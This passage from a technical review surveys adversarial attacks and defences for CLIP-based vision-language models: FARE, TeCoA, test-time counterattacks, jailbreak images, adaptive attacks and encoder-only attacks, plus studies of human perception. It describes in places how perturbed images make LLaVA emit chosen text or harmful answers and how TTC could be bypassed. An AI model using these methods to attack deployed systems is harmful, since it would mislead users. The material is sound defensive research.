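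In OpenFlamingo, all four fine-tuned encoders keep between 38% and 39% of their clean scores under attack at 2/255, so their ranking at that budget follows their clean performance. They differ in resistance to the attack only at 4/255, where FARE-2 keeps 23%, TeCoA-2 29%, FARE-4 30% and TeCoA-4 33%. In LLaVA, they already differ at 2/255, where the encoders trained at 4/255 keep 56% to 60% of their clean scores and those trained at 2/255 keep 46% to 47%.

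The same pattern appears when CLIP is used alone as a classifier. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders on 13 datasets not used in the fine-tuning. At 2/255, TeCoA-2 and FARE-2 were almost level, with average accuracies of 43.6% and 43.1%. At 4/255, accuracy fell to 27.0% for TeCoA-2 and 20.5% for FARE-2. The original CLIP scored 0% at both budgets.

### Chosen sentences, wrong captions and jailbreaks

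The same encoders blocked almost every attack meant to make the model output a particular sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues repeated their 10,000-step attack on LLaVA, which had always succeeded with the original encoder. With FARE-4 or TeCoA-4, none of the 150 attempts succeeded at either budget. Of the encoders trained at the smaller budget, FARE-2 let through three attempts at 4/255 and TeCoA-2 let through five. Five of those eight made LLaVA produce the advice to sell one's stocks.

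But with FARE-4, the untargeted attack at 4/255 still lowered LLaVA's COCO caption score from 102.4 to 40.9 and its accuracy on VQAv2 from 68.3% to 30.5%. The original encoder did much worse under attack, with a COCO score of 3.1 and an accuracy of 0%.

Schlarmann and colleagues write that their encoder, FARE-4, makes stealthy attacks by a third party impossible. Their evidence is that 150 attempts to make a model output exact copies of six texts all failed. If the attempts were independent, that result would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%. A third party could also mislead users without producing an exact sentence. The attack by Zhang and colleagues, which replaces the content of a picture, made an undefended model report false objects in its own words. The six-text test does not show how well FARE-4 would resist that attack.

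Schlarmann and colleagues also used the attack by Qi and colleagues to test jailbreaks at larger budgets, with 40 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests LLaVA answered with harmful text.

| Encoder | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA-4 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE-4 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

With FARE-4, an attack at eight times the training budget produced only three more harmful answers than no attack. Yet an attack at 4/255 spoiled most of the same model's captions. This may be partly because a jailbreak image has to work with many different requests, while an untargeted attack only has to spoil one caption. The jailbreak search may also have been too weak. Schlarmann and colleagues call the jailbreak test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness. The fine-tuned encoders also did not reduce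 the 13 or 14 harmful answers that LLaVA gave without any attack.

Even within classification, the result depends on which mistake the attacker tries to cause. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, report that robustness also degrades when attacks target broader categories, such as "mammal". A test that checks only whether the model still predicts the exact label does not measure this.

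### The price on clean pictures

The defences also lower scores on images that nobody has attacked, which are the great majority. In LLaVA, the average clean score falls by 7% with FARE-2, 15% with FARE-4, 19% with TeCoA-2 and 28% with TeCoA-4. FARE-4 lowers the score less than TeCoA-2 despite its larger perturbation budget in training, which supports the argument for staying close to the original vectors.

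FARE-4 lowers LLaVA's accuracy by 8% on general questions and by 26% on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. The larger loss is plausibly because recognising letters depends on fine detail, and FARE-4 trains the encoder to ignore small changes in colour values. LLaVA also makes more mistakes about which objects a picture contains. Its score on POPE, which tests this, falls from 84.5 with the original encoder to 80.8 with FARE-2, 76.3 with FARE-4 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4.

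TeCoA-2's training on ImageNet labels raises CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2%, but lowers its accuracy at classifying car models from 77.9% to 50.1%. TeCoA-4 lowers the car accuracy to 37.9%, while FARE-4 lowers it only to 63.8%. But on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, FARE-4 lowers accuracy from 62.6% to 18.3%, slightly below TeCoA-4's 22.5%.

Robust accuracy can look good because a model no longer distinguishes the classes. PCAM contains tissue images in two classes, so guessing gives about 50%. FARE-4 scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack at both 2/255 and 4/255. A model that gave every image the same label would also score about 50%, and no attack could lower that.

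### A defence that alters the picture again

Test-time defences process each image before the model classifies it, without changing the model's weights. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) propose test-time counterattack (TTC), which uses CLIP to perturb the attacked image again. TTC relies on what they call false stability. A little random noise moved a clean image's vector noticeably, but the same noise moved an attacked image's vector unusually little.

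Their explanation is that PGD has already pushed the attacked image in the direction the encoder is most sensitive to. Random noise is spread over all directions and has only a tiny component in that one, so it has little further effect.

TTC first adds random noise of up to 4/255 to the picture x and measures how far the vector moves, relative to its length:

τ = ‖f(x + noise) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

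If τ is at least 0.2, TTC treats the picture as clean and passes it on with only the noise added. If τ is smaller, TTC runs a few steps of PGD to find a change δ, again of at most 4/255, that moves the vector as far as possible from f(x). This search needs no label, because it only aims to move away from the current vector. TTC then adds a weighted average of the changes from all the steps to the picture, giving later steps more weight. The hope is that this will move a picture trapped in the wrong place to a better one.

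Xing and colleagues compared TTC with other defences on 16 classification datasets, using ten-step PGD attacks at 1/255 and then at 4/255. They fine-tuned their own TeCoA and FARE encoders on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 61.51 | 2.70 | 0.09 |
| TeCoA-1 | 40.25 | 26.54 | 6.51 |
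| TeCoA-4 | 35.57 | – | 10.03 |
| FARE-1 | 51.02 | 20.00 | 1.50 |
| FARE-4 | 46.17 | – | 3.67 |
| Random noise of up to 4/255 | 61.61 | 3.86 | 0.06 |
| Nine flipped or cropped views | 61.79 | 33.28 | 7.79 |
| TTC with two steps | 59.75 | 39.17 | – |
| TTC with five steps | 55.99 | – | 20.63 |

TeCoA-1 keeps about a quarter of its 1/255 accuracy when the budget rises to 4/255, while FARE-1 keeps less than a tenth. FARE-1 looks like a reasonable compromise only at 1/255, where it is 6.5 points less robust than TeCoA-1 but 10.8 points more accurate on clean images. Training at 4/255 makes both methods a little more robust at that budget, but lowers the clean accuracy of each by about another five points.

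TTC has the highest robust accuracy at both budgets. It also seems to lose the least accuracy as the budget grows, but Xing and colleagues increased the number of counterattack steps from two to five between the two tests. A real user would not know the attacker's budget and so could not make that adjustment. Xing and colleagues recommend at most three steps when the attack is unknown, because extra steps can damage the image.

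Clean accuracy on ImageNet falls sharply, from 59.69% without a defence to 49.39% with two steps and 34.00% with five. The average drop over 16 datasets is much smaller because accuracy on many of the others hardly falls.

The averages also include PCAM, on which guessing would be right half the time. At 4/255, TTC scores 47.39% on PCAM and TeCoA-4 scores 44.13%. Without PCAM, TTC's average at 4/255 would fall from 20.63% to 18.9% and TeCoA-4's from 10.03% to 7.8%, so TTC would still lead clearly.

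### What the attacker knows about the defence

The attacker in these tests had CLIP's weights and gradients but did not know what the user did to the picture afterwards. For TeCoA and FARE, this is a full white-box attack, because the whole defence is in the weights. For TTC, it amounts to a transfer attack from an undefended model to a defended one, because the attacker computed the picture on CLIP alone, without the counterattack that TTC applies before CLIP. The table therefore compares the defences under two threat models, and the one for TTC is easier to withstand.

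In practice, a third party who plants a picture online may guess that an application uses CLIP without knowing how the application prepares its images. But this ignorance is a weak basis for a claim of robustness, because the code for TTC is public and an attacker who suspects that a system uses TTC can practise against it.

Xing and colleagues discuss this limitation openly. They cite a 2022 study by Croce, Gowal and others, which tested such defences on conventional image classifiers and showed that adaptive attacks can circumvent them. They also describe how an adaptive attack on TTC could work. The attacker would no longer maximise the classification loss of the picture x′ itself but the loss after the counterattack δ*:

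maximise L( f(x′ + δ*(x′)) ) over all x′ in the ball.

The difficulty is that δ* is the result of a search, so its gradient is expensive to compute. Xing and colleagues suggest replacing the search by a single step from a random starting point δ⁰, with step size η:

δ*(x′) ≈ δ⁰ + η · ∇‖f(x′ + δ⁰) − f(x′)‖, with the gradient taken at δ⁰.

With this approximation, the attacker can run ordinary PGD on the whole process. Xing and colleagues write that such an attack may break the defence, but they give no results for it. The figures of 39.17% and 20.63% are therefore upper bounds on TTC's robust accuracy, which may be much lower.

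An attacker could also target the threshold. TTC counterattacks only when τ is below 0.2, so the attacker could look for an image that fools CLIP and also reacts strongly to random noise. TTC would then add only the noise, which on its own leaves an accuracy of 3.86% at 1/255. When Xing and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.05, so that TTC rarely counterattacked, average robust accuracy at 1/255 dropped from 39.17% to 4.56%. A test would be needed to show whether a perturbation of 1/255 can both fool CLIP and keep τ at 0.2 or above.

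The ranking of encoders could also reverse if the attacker knows about the defence. Against an attacker who doesn't, TTC works better on the original CLIP (39.17% at 1/255) than on FARE-1 (33.85%), because the counterattack depends on the encoder's sensitivity, which fine-tuning reduces. But if an adaptive attack cancelled the counterattack completely, the defended system would be roughly as robust as its encoder alone, which is 20.00% for FARE-1 and 2.70% for the original CLIP. TTC may therefore work much better on FARE-1 when the attacker knows about the defence.

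Later work has found weaknesses that attackers can exploit without inside knowledge. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, describe TTC as fragile under strong attacks because the counterattack starts from the corrupted picture and the all-or-nothing threshold cannot adapt to how badly the picture is corrupted. Their version uses several views of the picture and adapts the counterattack.

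Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, applied light random transformations to images before an undefended model processed them. This raised the model's performance under attack from near zero to a level comparable with that of their robust models. They describe the method as a black-box defence, so the claim covers only attackers without full access. An attacker who expects random transformations can compute the perturbation over many random versions of the image, much as Han and colleagues did with rearranged web pages.

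Adversarial fine-tuning has an advantage against adaptive attacks because an attacker who has the model's weights has nothing further to discover about the defence. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* reports that researchers regard adversarial training as the most effective strategy, particularly because it is resilient to these attacks.

### Newer training methods

Newer methods train on different attacks, but the small training budget often stays the same. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* starts from a weakness in how TeCoA generates its attacked images. TeCoA compares each image with a single phrase, such as "A photo of a dog". On six ImageNet animal classes, these attacks always lowered the image's similarity to that phrase. They lowered its similarity to fuller descriptions written by a language model in only 64.8% of cases, and in 28.6% when the comparison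 also used separate patches of the image.

An encoder trained on these attacks may therefore learn to resist changes that matter only for one wording. The new method, SAFT, computes each attack against five descriptions per class. Its main version, SAFT-L, takes the descriptions from a language model and discards those too far from the class name.

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on 15 datasets not used in training. All the encoders were trained on Tiny-ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 1/255. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR both extend TeCoA's approach. PMG-AFT keeps the encoder's outputs close to those of the original CLIP, and TGA-ZSR uses text to guide which parts of the image the encoder relies on.

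| Method | Clean | 1/255, 100-step PGD | 1/255, AutoAttack | 4/255, 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.08 | 26.00 | 23.64 | 2.31 |
| PMG-AFT | 37.42 | 27.54 | 26.69 | 6.47 |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.58 | 31.50 | 28.89 | 7.13 |
| SAFT-L | 55.27 | 35.35 | 30.06 | 8.65 |

SAFT-L ranks first on average at both budgets and also has good clean accuracy, but at 4/255 it misclassifies more than 90% of attacked images. At 1/255, it leads TGA-ZSR by 3.85 points under PGD but only 1.17 points under AutoAttack, so much of the apparent progress depends on which attack is used.

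SAFT-L beats PMG-AFT on 14 of the 15 datasets at 1/255, but on only seven at 4/255. Its average at 4/255 is still higher, mostly because of simple sets of everyday objects and animals, such as STL-10, where it scores 43.40% against 19.54%. PMG-AFT does better on textures, flowers, satellite images and several others, although both methods score below 4% there. The change is sharpest on PCAM, where the two methods score 47.09% and 48.92% at 1/255, but SAFT-L scores 0.01% and PMG-AFT 24.33% at 4/255.

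These encoders were attacked at four times their training budget, so their low scores do not show what the same methods could achieve with training at 4/255. Good results at 1/255 are still a poor guide to results at 4/255, even for methods with similar scores. TeCoA and PMG-AFT differ by 1.5 points at 1/255, but PMG-AFT's accuracy at 4/255 is almost three times TeCoA's.

The kind of attack used in training also affects how well robustness carries over in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a large one. In *Confound from All Sides, Distill with Resilience*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that distillation on untargeted attacks fails to transfer robustness to datasets not used in training. They train on attacks with several objectives instead.

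Malik and colleagues question repairing a finished encoder, as FARE does by fine-tuning it to stay compatible with the original CLIP. In their comparison of vision-language models, encoders that had gone through large-scale adversarial training on images and text were consistently more robust than encoders fine-tuned in this way. They then trained complete vision-language models on attacked images. This added another 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3% accuracy on questions when the encoder was already robust, but it made models with an ordinary encoder worse on both clean and attacked images. Training the rest of the model this way therefore seems to require robust image vectors.

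The tests of large-scale training used budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 and scored captions and answers. SAFT's main tests used 1/255 and scored class labels, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly. FARE has to resist attacks while imitating an encoder that reacts strongly to them, and large-scale training avoids this constraint, which is the main one on FARE.

### One name, several models

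Names such as TeCoA and FARE refer to training methods. Researchers usually train their own encoders for each comparison, so encoders with the same name can differ greatly. Even a label such as "FARE at 4/255" is ambiguous, because 4/255 may be the budget used in training or in testing.

An encoder's measured robustness can depend heavily on its training data. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, FARE's robust accuracy at 1/255 was 17.88% after training on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 26.00% for TeCoA. After training on the full ImageNet, FARE reached 30.86% and TeCoA 31.29%, although the training was also shorter and one of the 15 test datasets was different. PMG-AFT had the highest robust accuracy with ImageNet training, at 32.78%, compared with 30.82% for SAFT-L.

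The size of CLIP matters just as much. When the same researchers retrained FARE on Tiny-ImageNet with the larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP instead of ViT-B/32, its robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 17.88% to 43.51%.

The effect of differences in the attack is harder to isolate. TeCoA encoders trained on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255 score 6.51% at 4/255 in the tests by Xing and colleagues and 2.31% in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*. The first test used ten steps of PGD and the second used a hundred. The longer attack would explain a drop, but PMG-AFT falls only from 7.03% to 6.47% between the same two tests, so attack length cannot be the whole explanation. The TeCoA encoders probably differ between the tests, and their clean accuracies do differ.

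The largest discrepancy is for FARE-4 at 4/255, where Xing and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 3.67% and Schlarmann and colleagues measured 32.4%. Their test datasets only partly overlap, but the gap is also large on single datasets. On Oxford Pets, for example, the figures are 0.30% and 50.7%. Schlarmann and colleagues found the higher accuracy despite using the stronger attack, with two APGD searches of 100 steps each, so the difference in attacks can't explain the gap. They had trained a large CLIP on ImageNet against ten-step attacks, while Xing and colleagues had trained theirs on TinyImageNet against two-step attacks.

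## What human viewers and image measures say about small changes

Researchers often justify small budgets by saying that people cannot see the changes. Schlarmann and colleagues call their targeted attacks on LLaVA at 4/255 "imperceptible". Invisibility matters mainly to a third party who plants a picture online, and most of all when the model's answer gives no hint of an attack. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered images by up to 8/255 while requiring the answer to stay exactly the same. The attack lowered the model's confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones. Because the answer did not change, a user who read it would have only the picture as a possible sign of the attack.

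A budget limits the size of a change, but people may still be able to see it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial images are imperceptible by definition. They chose a budget of 32/255 for their experiment because viewers could notice a change that large on a computer screen.

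### What a viewer could notice

Whether a viewer can see a change of a given size depends partly on the picture and the screen. A screen's brightness does not rise in proportion to the colour value. A common approximation is that it rises with the value to the power of 2.2, so adding k levels to a grey value v brightens that spot by

((v + k) / v)^2.2 − 1.

| Change | Dark area (value 20) | Middle grey (value 120) | Bright area (value 220) |
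|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 11% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 2 levels | 23% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 levels | 49% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| 8 levels | 110% | 15% | 8.2% |

A common rule of thumb is that people can just distinguish two large adjoining areas when their brightness differs by about 1%. A change of one level (1/255) can therefore be visible along a long edge in a smooth area, like the bands sometimes seen in photographs of a clear sky. But attacks often change neighbouring pixels in different directions, and these fine patterns are much harder to see because the eye blends them together. Room light reflected from the screen also hides differences in dark areas. Even so, Elsayed and colleagues informally noticed that their attacks used dark regions, where a small change can look larger.

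People spot a difference between two versions of a picture side by side more easily than they recognise tampering in a single picture. The victim of a third-party attack normally has no original for comparison, so a change that people detect side by side may still be inconspicuous enough for the attacker.

The main experiments by Elsayed and colleagues and by Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, asked people what a picture showed or resembled. They therefore measured whether the changes influenced people, not whether people noticed them. An experimenter could measure noticing directly by showing people altered and unaltered pictures and asking which were altered. One viewer may see a faint grain in the sky and still be sure the picture shows a horse, while another may notice nothing and still lean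 slightly towards the attacker's label.

### Whether small changes influence people

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. The participants pressed a button to say which of two classes, such as cat or dog, each photograph belonged to. The researchers could not compute gradients for a human brain, so they computed each perturbation on ten image classifiers at once, adding a layer to each that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does.

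A perturbation might cause mistakes just by lowering picture quality. To check for this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed photographs with the perturbation flipped upside down, so that it no longer lined up with the picture. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on attacked photographs than on those with the flipped perturbation. Lower picture quality alone does not explain the second result.

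In another test, both answer choices were wrong. For example, participants might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". With a budget of 40/255, they chose the class targeted by the perturbation more often than chance in all three groups of images. The bias was statistically significant in quick responses but not in slow ones.

People generally still saw the original object when they had no time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat-and-dog test without a time limit and found an error rate of 13.5% on attacked photographs, compared with 8.9% in the control condition. They think such a large perturbation may hide parts of the picture that people need to tell the animals apart.

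Veerabadran and colleagues then tested 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 in three online experiments, with about 390 people in each. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, one version of an omelette photograph might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants would choose which looked more like a cat. Nothing in the original photograph favours either version, so even a very weak effect of the perturbations can show up in the choices.

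In 52% of trials at 2/255, people in that experiment chose the version that the attack predicted, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The effect was statistically reliable and grew with the budget. A neural network that was not used to make the images chose the predicted version in 85.3% of trials. If each choice is either a response to the perturbation or a guess, people responded to the perturbation in about 4% of trials and the network in about 71%.

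These results do not show whether people could see the changes at 2/255, because someone may see a pattern clearly and still find it no more cat-like than the other one. Veerabadran and colleagues found no credible evidence that conspicuous perturbations, such as textures in a plain sky, influenced people more than inconspicuous ones. When participants classified a single altered image, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

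Veerabadran and colleagues did not test a budget of 1/255. They also designed their perturbations to keep working when the picture was rotated, shifted or resized, because participants used different screens and sat at different distances. An ordinary attack on a vision-language model doesn't have to withstand these changes and may produce patterns that influence people less.

Earlier studies disagreed about how much people share the mistakes of neural networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could anticipate a machine's label for many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found only weak agreement between people and machines, which varied greatly across people and images. Agreement fell to near chance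 in experiments that controlled for details such as the choice of images and answer options. Many of the images in these studies were synthetic or obviously altered, so the dispute has little bearing on photographs changed by 4/255.

### Measuring similarity with SSIM and LPIPS

Because studies with people take time, researchers often use automatic measures of image similarity instead. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports its claim of "excellent imperceptibility" with example pictures and similarity scores.

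One common measure is the structural similarity index, or SSIM. It compares small patches at the same position in two images and averages the results. For one pair of patches, the score is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + a)(2σ₁₂ + b) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + a)(σ₁² + σ₂² + b)],

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average values of the two patches, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is high when both patches get lighter and darker in the same places. On a scale from 0 to 1, the constants a and b are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. They keep the score stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical patches score 1.

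The formula gives the same noise very different scores in different parts of a picture. The table compares a completely flat patch with a textured one whose values have a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 levels. In both, every pixel moves up or down at random by the full budget.

| Budget | SSIM, flat patch | SSIM, textured patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2/255 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
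| 4/255 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 8/255 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

At 8/255, the noise adds a pattern to the flat patch but barely changes the textured patch's existing pattern. If a fifth of a picture were flat and the rest textured, the average structural similarity (SSIM) score would be about 0.86, which doesn't show how much the flat part has changed. Brightening a flat middle-grey patch evenly by eight levels would leave its SSIM at 0.998, although the L-infinity distance is the same as for the noise.

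The other common measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), feeds both images into a trained neural network and compares the network's internal values at several layers. It weights the differences to match people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looks more like the original. A score of 0 means no difference, and higher scores mean the images are less similar. LPIPS can account for patterns that span many pixels, but an attack designed to disturb neural networks may affect the LPIPS score more than it affects what a person sees.

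Neither score has a fixed value at which a change becomes visible on every picture and screen. An attacker can also optimise a score directly. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes earlier work that created adversarial images by maximising their SSIM with the originals. A high SSIM is weaker evidence of invisibility for such images, because the search may have found changes that people can see but that barely lower the score.

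### L-infinity distance as a measure of perception

Sharif and colleagues argue that a small distance between two images in L-infinity or a similar norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike.

Two images can look much the same even when the L-infinity distance between them is large. Sharif and colleagues give examples of 32-by-32 photographs that looked similar to the originals after slight rotations and shifts, though their L-infinity distance was at least 0.87, or about 222 levels. Moving a picture sideways by a single pixel exceeds a budget of 4/255 if any two side-by-side pixels differ by more than four levels, as they do in almost every photograph. According to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), models hardened against L-infinity attacks remained vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

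To test whether a small distance is enough to ensure that two images look alike, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people for three online studies, one for each of three norms. Some participants labelled the original pictures, some labelled ordinary adversarial images, and others labelled images designed to mislead both people and the network within the same distance limit. If people label the original and the altered picture differently, the two do not look alike. In the study of the L0 norm, which counts the pixels that changed, altering about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits cut people's accuracy to 3%.

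This experiment shows that a perturbation limit can allow changes that mislead people, but most attackers don't try to mislead people. Sharif and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that the adversarial changes to images in earlier papers were visible.

Veerabadran and colleagues also found more direct evidence that changes of equal size can differ in visibility. They compared a perturbation with its mirror image on the same photograph. Both had the same L-infinity size and overall statistics, but people perceived more distortion from the unflipped version. Visibility therefore depends on how a change fits the picture, which a limit on each separate colour value does not measure.

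### When a change alters the right answer

A change within the budget can also alter what the picture shows, so that a model that keeps its original answer is wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such cases invariance adversarial examples. They define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change to image x that makes people assign it to a different class. If the budget is larger than ε*(x), a model that gives the same answer for every image within the budget must be wrong about some of them.

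Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits, both with a program and by hand, to make people read them as different digits. The program looked for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. They counted an attempt as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit. At a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and manual editing on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

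One model was certified to be 87% accurate under perturbations of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the manually edited digits. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it counted the original labels as correct, and many of those no longer matched what people saw.

Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about 77/255 and 102/255, so these figures cannot be applied to photographs at 4/255. Tramèr and colleagues also replaced the main object in two photographs, turning a goldfinch into a pineapple and a hermit crab into a strawberry. These edits had L2 lengths of 19 and 22, too large for a budget of 4/255, which allows at most 6.09 on a 224-by-224 image. Smaller edits might also change what a photograph shows.

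On very small photographs, an attack with a budget of 8/255 can make the original object too unclear to recognise. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that correctly labelled 73.71% of 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the classifier got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid.

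In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, apparently because the attack had created a recognisable picture of the wrong object. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked images correctly, assuming they get right every image that the classifier did. Because the attacks targeted the classifier, this figure does not measure people's robust accuracy. An attack computed against human vision might fool them more often.

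The study was small, and some of its 32-by-32 pictures are hard to recognise even without an attack. The estimate implies that people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Their accuracy on the clean versions was 25% higher on average, but they still misread more than a tenth of those, so the attack did not cause every error. Poor resolution cannot be the only reason either, because each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

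These results weaken Croce and colleagues' justification for the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10, which was that every permitted change leaves the true label intact. The classifier's robustness probably contributed to the results, because a hardened model resists many meaningless patterns, so the attacks that still succeed are more likely to change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that attacks computed on robust networks fool people more easily. It is unclear how often attacks at 4/255 on a vision-language model with a hardened encoder would fool people.

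### The case for keeping the L-infinity ball

Despite these objections, the L-infinity ball has practical advantages. Anyone can check whether an image lies inside it, and the answer does not depend on the viewer or screen. Two research groups can test the same model on the same set of permitted changes. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) calls norms "convenient to implement and to study mathematically" and explains why he prefers L-infinity to other norms.

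In one example from handwritten digits, a 7 and a 9 are only 3.21 apart in L2 distance. Noise that changes every pixel of a 28-by-28 digit by 0.3 moves it an L2 distance of 8.4, even though people can usually still read the digit. The noisy 7 is therefore further from the original 7 in L2 distance than the 9 is. L-infinity distance matches human judgement better in this case, since it is 0.3 for the noisy 7 and 0.996 for the 9.

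An image measure that always matched human judgement would be very hard to build. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying every image perfectly. With such a distance, one could classify a new image by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example.

A model's error on an image within the perturbation budget still counts as a failure if the picture's meaning has not changed. OpenFlamingo's giraffe caption for a photograph of horses was wrong whether or not a viewer could spot the change of 1/255. The low error rates at 16/255 in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people can still recognise the objects in most ordinary photographs at 4/255. The argument is weaker for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images,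 their unchanged classifier's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

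## Attacks without the model's weights, and on deployed systems

In most of the experiments at 1/255 and 4/255, the attackers had all the weights of the model they attacked. Attackers with less access can compute the change to the image using the model's public parts or a different model, but they usually need a larger budget or get a less precise result.

### Attacks that use only the vision encoder

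A gray-box attacker who has the encoder can scramble the image vectors before they reach the language model. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, did this with the version of CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo both use. Besides the patch vectors, CLIP produces one summary vector, called the class token. Earlier attacks often targeted the class token, but vision-language models typically read the patch vectors. VEAttack therefore turns the patch vectors away from their original directions:

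minimise cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ), with no component of δ larger than ε,

where f(x) stands for the patch vectors of image x. The search ran for 100 PGD steps and needed no caption, question or language model.

The table compares these results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with those of Schlarmann and colleagues, who attacked the same model with access to all its weights. Both studies attacked 500 images per task.

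| Task | No attack | All weights, 2/255 | Encoder only, 2/255 | All weights, 4/255 | Encoder only, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 4.0 | 10.8 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 77.5 | 1.6 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| TextVQA (accuracy) | 37.1% | 0.5% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| VQAv2 (accuracy) | 74.5% | 2.9% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 38.4% |

Keeping the language model secret gave almost no protection for captions but helped considerably for questions, where LLaVA kept about half of its VQAv2 accuracy at 4/255. On every task, the encoder-only attack at 4/255 did less damage than the full attack at 2/255, so doubling the budget did not make up for the missing weights. A larger budget would probably not have closed the gap either, because Mei and colleagues found that the damage levelled off at about 8/255.

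One likely reason is that the attack changes the image but not the question. A model that cannot interpret the image can still guess from the question, and many VQAv2 questions have only a few plausible answers. An attacker with all the weights can push the model towards an answer that is certainly wrong, such as "Maybe". Mei and colleagues also found that LLaVA gave more attention to the user's words when answering questions than when writing captions.

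The encoder-only attack, VEAttack, has an advantage when the attacker does not know what the user will ask. Mei and colleagues used all of LLaVA's weights to compute images at 4/255 that spoil captions. When they reused those images for VQAv2 questions, accuracy was 45.9%. Images computed to spoil VQAv2 answers left a caption score of 58.5. VEAttack did more damage in both cases with one set of changes for any task, leaving VQAv2 accuracy at 38.4% and the caption score at 7.1.

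Mei and colleagues support their method with a proof that the damage must reach the language model. Suppose the connecting module multiplies the image vectors by a matrix W. If σ is the smallest singular value of W, then

size of the change after the module ≥ σ × size of the change before it.

The measured σ for LLaVA-1.5-7B is about 0.597, so at least about 60% of the change would get through. However, the proof assumes a purely linear module, and LLaVA-1.5 has a small nonlinear network there. A large change in the vectors also does not guarantee a wrong answer, as the experiments with massive activations showed, so the measured scores are better evidence than the proof.

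The strength of an encoder-only attack also depends on the choice of loss. At 2/255, VEAttack, whose loss measures changes in the direction of the patch vectors, lowered LLaVA's COCO score to 10.8. The score was 43.6 when the loss targeted the class token instead, and 46.9 when it used the patch vectors but measured Euclidean distance.

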